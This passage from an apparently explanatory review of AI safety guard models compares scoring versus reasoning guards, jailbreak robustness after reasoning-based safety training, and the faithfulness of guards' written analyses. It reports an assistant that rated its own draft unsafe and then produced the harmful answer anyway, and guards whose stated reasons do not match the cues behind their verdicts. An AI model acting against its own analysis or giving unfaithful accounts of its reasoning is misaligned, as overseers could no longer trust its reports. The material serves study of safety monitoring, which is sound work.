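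Lek and colleagues tested whether the scoring method was responsible by having LLaDA-Guard predict a verdict token directly, using the same weights. Average F1 on five benchmarks fell by about four points, with a drop of about eight points on the two response benchmarks and less than two on each of the three prompt benchmarks. This comparison favours the scoring method because the researchers had trained the weights to score text, not to predict a verdict. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a second copy of the base model as an ordinary guard on the same 40,000 examples.

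Other tests examined which parts of a text the guards respond to. In one, the researchers showed the guards XSTest prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recomputed the probability each guard gave to "unsafe" at every step. The ordinary guards' probabilities often jumped from near zero to near one when a suspicious phrase appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's tended to rise more gradually.

A sudden jump can be correct. In "How do I kill a person?", the last word makes the question harmful, so a good detector should react sharply to it. Prompts in which harmless context follows a suspicious phrase are more informative. In one example, the user asks about credit card details and the text then makes clear that their owner is fictional. A guard that judged the whole text would lower its probability again. Counting how often each guard lowers its probability over many such prompts would be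 a better measure than the smoothness of the curve.

The position of the decisive phrase also matters. When Lek and colleagues moved the phrase and added harmless filler, several ordinary guards did much worse if it came early in a long input. LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1 wherever the phrase was. They plotted each guard relative to its own best result, so the curves show how stable each guard is, not which one detects the most harm.

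The user's prompt also influenced LLaDA-Guard's verdicts on responses much less than WildGuard's. The test mentioned earlier showed the guards 250 safe responses, each once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the share of responses labelled unsafe by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 20.8 for Llama Guard 3, 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.4 for NemoGuard, an ordinary guard with separate input templates. A developer who only wants to fix this problem can therefore use a better template, which is much simpler than a new training method.

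LLaDA-Guard's main disadvantage is that it requires more computation. An ordinary guard needs one pass through the network to reach a verdict, while LLaDA-Guard needs six, one for each combination of two labels and three selections of hidden tokens. The passes can run in parallel, so the delay need not be six times as long, but the operator still pays for all six. Lek and colleagues tested LLaDA-Guard only in English.

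### Reasoning before the verdict

A guard model can also write out an analysis before it classifies a text, as GuardReasoner does. Liu and colleagues argue that this reasoning makes a guard more accurate, better able to explain its classifications, and better at handling unfamiliar text.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested the claim about accuracy by training models on GuardReasoner's dataset, once with the written reasoning and once with only the labels, and keeping everything else the same. The table gives average F1 across prompt harm, response harm and refusal detection.

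| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

Reasoning made no difference to the Llama model. It hurt T5, but Na treats that result only as supporting evidence because this type of model may have trouble generating a verdict after a long text. ModernBERT, which can't generate text, processes the whole input at once and outputs three labels. It did slightly better than the released 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of GuardReasoner, which scored 82.05 and 82.50. ModernBERT is also a newer kind of model, so Na claims only that a small classifier without reasoning is good enough for these benchmarks.

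*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) also kept the base model and training data the same but reached the opposite conclusion. Its reasoning guard learned from analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and outperformed the version without reasoning. The gains were largest on harder benchmarks, including the responses to XSTest questions.

The two results may be compatible. Na's Llama model is very small, and its reasoning may be too poor to help. The two studies also used written analyses from different sources. Na also suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to make a difference, and an average over many easy examples can hide an improvement on a few difficult ones. Training a small and a large model on both sets of analyses, and reporting easy and difficult examples separately, would help show whether the results are compatible.

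A classifier's reasoning doesn't make up for missing training data. *ReasoningShield* (2025) tested GuardReasoner on the intermediate reasoning that other models write before they answer. GuardReasoner's three versions averaged F1 scores of 78.7 to 80.6. The smallest version of the paper's own classifier, which has the same base model as the smallest GuardReasoner but was built for this kind of text, averaged 87.5. These figures come from the classifier's developers, but the gap is large.

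Guards that reason before giving a verdict also differ widely from one another. Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning was less affected by added refusal sentences than GuardReasoner 8B, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard handled long texts better. The base model and training data probably matter more for these weaknesses than whether the guard reasons.

### The cost of reasoning, and when it may be worth paying

A guard that reasons has to generate its analysis one token at a time before giving a verdict. Na estimates that this takes about 100 times as much computation as his small classifier. His formula multiplies the number of generated tokens by the ratio of the models' sizes, as if each new token required another pass over the whole input. Systems normally store and reuse the results for earlier tokens, so the actual difference should be smaller. The delay remains because the model still has to generate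 the tokens in sequence.

Na also reports that the reasoning guard caught far fewer harmful texts than his classifier at a very low false-alarm rate. After writing an analysis, a guard tends to assign near certainty to its verdict, so nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1. This leaves an operator little room to adjust the threshold, because a text the guard misjudged may have the same extreme score as one it judged correctly.

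One compromise is to run a fast guard on every message and send only uncertain cases to a slower one. Google's researchers did this with their probes, and HaloGuard's developers recommend it for their two models. This works only if the fast guard's confidence is reliable, so good calibration matters even though it has only a small effect on F1.

Reasoning may be more useful when the rules change. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard takes the operator's policy as input with each text, so the operator can change a rule without retraining the guard. Na's classifier has fixed outputs and would need new labels and more training for every policy change. His benchmarks each use one fixed set of labels, so they don't test whether reasoning helps a guard apply unfamiliar rules.

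Researchers could test that ability by extending the idea of counterfactual pairs from texts to policies. They would give a guard the same text under two policies, one that forbids it and one that allows it, and count how often the guard gets both verdicts right. A guard that relied on alarming words and ignored the policy would give the same verdict both times and fail every pair. The original Llama Guard's training used a similar idea, with examples in which a category had been deleted from the policy.

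### Training an assistant to reason about safety

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose reasoning as a replacement for ordinary refusal training. They argue that a model already knows enough from its first stage of training to recognise most jailbreaks, but that learning to give a stock refusal doesn't teach it to use this knowledge.

As evidence, they gave an assistant with ordinary refusal training four kinds of jailbreak that its training data did not cover. Its single most likely answer was harmful in 61% of cases on average. When they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and counted a failure only if all of them were harmful, the rate fell to 18%.

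This test is lenient. An assistant that gives a harmful answer to a prompt 90% of the time would almost always pass, because if its answers are independent, the chance that all 64 are harmful is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. The result shows that the model can answer most of these prompts safely, but not that it reliably recognises the harm, since some of the safe answers could be accidental.

The training method they propose gives better evidence. It has three steps:

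1. GPT-4o receives each harmful request together with written guidelines. They tell it to analyse the request in stages, rate the safety of each stage from 0 to 1, and base the final answer on the lowest rating.
2. Two other models check the results, and the researchers keep only those that follow the guidelines and end in a refusal.
3. They remove the guidelines from the input and fine-tune the assistant on the request, the analysis and the refusal. The assistant thus learns to produce the analysis without being given the guidelines. The user sees only the final answer.

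The comparison group received the same harmful requests paired with direct refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from two sizes of Llama-3.1, using each model's single most likely answer to each request.

| Test requests | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks, average of four kinds | 61.4 | 16.3 | 69.1 | 15.3 |

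Ordinary refusal training was enough for direct requests, and reasoning helped almost only on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 both selected the training refusals and graded the test answers, so the assistant may partly have learned to produce answers that this guard model rates as safe. But the difference is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

The quality of the written analyses also mattered a lot. When a 32-billion-parameter model wrote them instead of GPT-4o, the 8B assistant gave harmful answers to 51.9% of the jailbreaks. Adding guidelines on matters such as the user's intention and cultural context reduced this to 23.3%. The assistant may therefore have learned some of what looks like its own knowledge from the model that wrote its examples.

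Two existing methods that train a model's internal representations directly did better than reasoning on the most difficult jailbreaks. When all three started from the same assistant, 2% to 4% of answers were harmful with these methods, compared with 26% with reasoning. Reasoning did not greatly increase over-refusal. The reasoning model scored 92% on XSTest, and the standard Llama assistant scored 95%. This comparison doesn't include the model with ordinary refusal training, so it can't show whether reasoning causes more or less over-refusal than direct refusals do.

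### Whether the stated reasons match the cues

A guard's verdict may depend on something other than the written analysis that appears to explain it. Na had a reasoning guard write its analysis again for the same input, and the most common verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. He also trained a probe on the guard's activations at the point of the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the analysis. In the example he shows, the probe already indicated "harmful" near the beginning, and its confidence barely changed afterwards.

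Na concludes that the guard's verdict is often fixed before it generates its reasoning. Reasoning can't add information that wasn't in the input, but it can make the verdict easier to compute. Na's tests suggest that it rarely does so on his benchmarks. The 5% of verdicts that change could still matter if they are mostly on difficult texts, where an operator would want the guard to reason.

An assistant's answer can also contradict its own analysis. Wang, Qin and colleagues found this when they trained assistants on simpler versions of their examples. When the examples included an analysis but no safety ratings, the assistant gave harmful answers to 30.0% of one kind of jailbreak, compared with 31.5% after ordinary refusal training. Adding ratings reduced the rate to 11.0%, but in one published example the assistant gave its own draft the lowest possible safety rating and then produced the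 harmful answer anyway. The rate fell to 4.5% only when the training examples also taught the assistant to act on its analysis, by stating just before the answer what the lowest rating meant for the answer.

The classifier in *Paved with True Intents* showed a similar mismatch between its descriptions of intent and its verdicts. A detector's written analysis is therefore a poor guide to which cues it uses. With LLaDA-Guard, researchers can measure this more directly by hiding one token at a time and recording how much the score changes. This can reveal a word that affects the verdict even if it would not appear in a written explanation.

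The same approach works for guards that write out their reasoning. Researchers could add a refusal sentence to a harmful response, as Feng and colleagues did, and select the cases where the verdict changes to "harmless". The added sentence caused the change, so an accurate analysis should mention it. If the guard instead writes that the content is harmless, its stated reason doesn't match the cue it used. A second test would edit the analysis but not the text, for instance by replacing a correct description of the harm with an incorrect one. If the verdict stays the same, the guard isn't using that part of its analysis.
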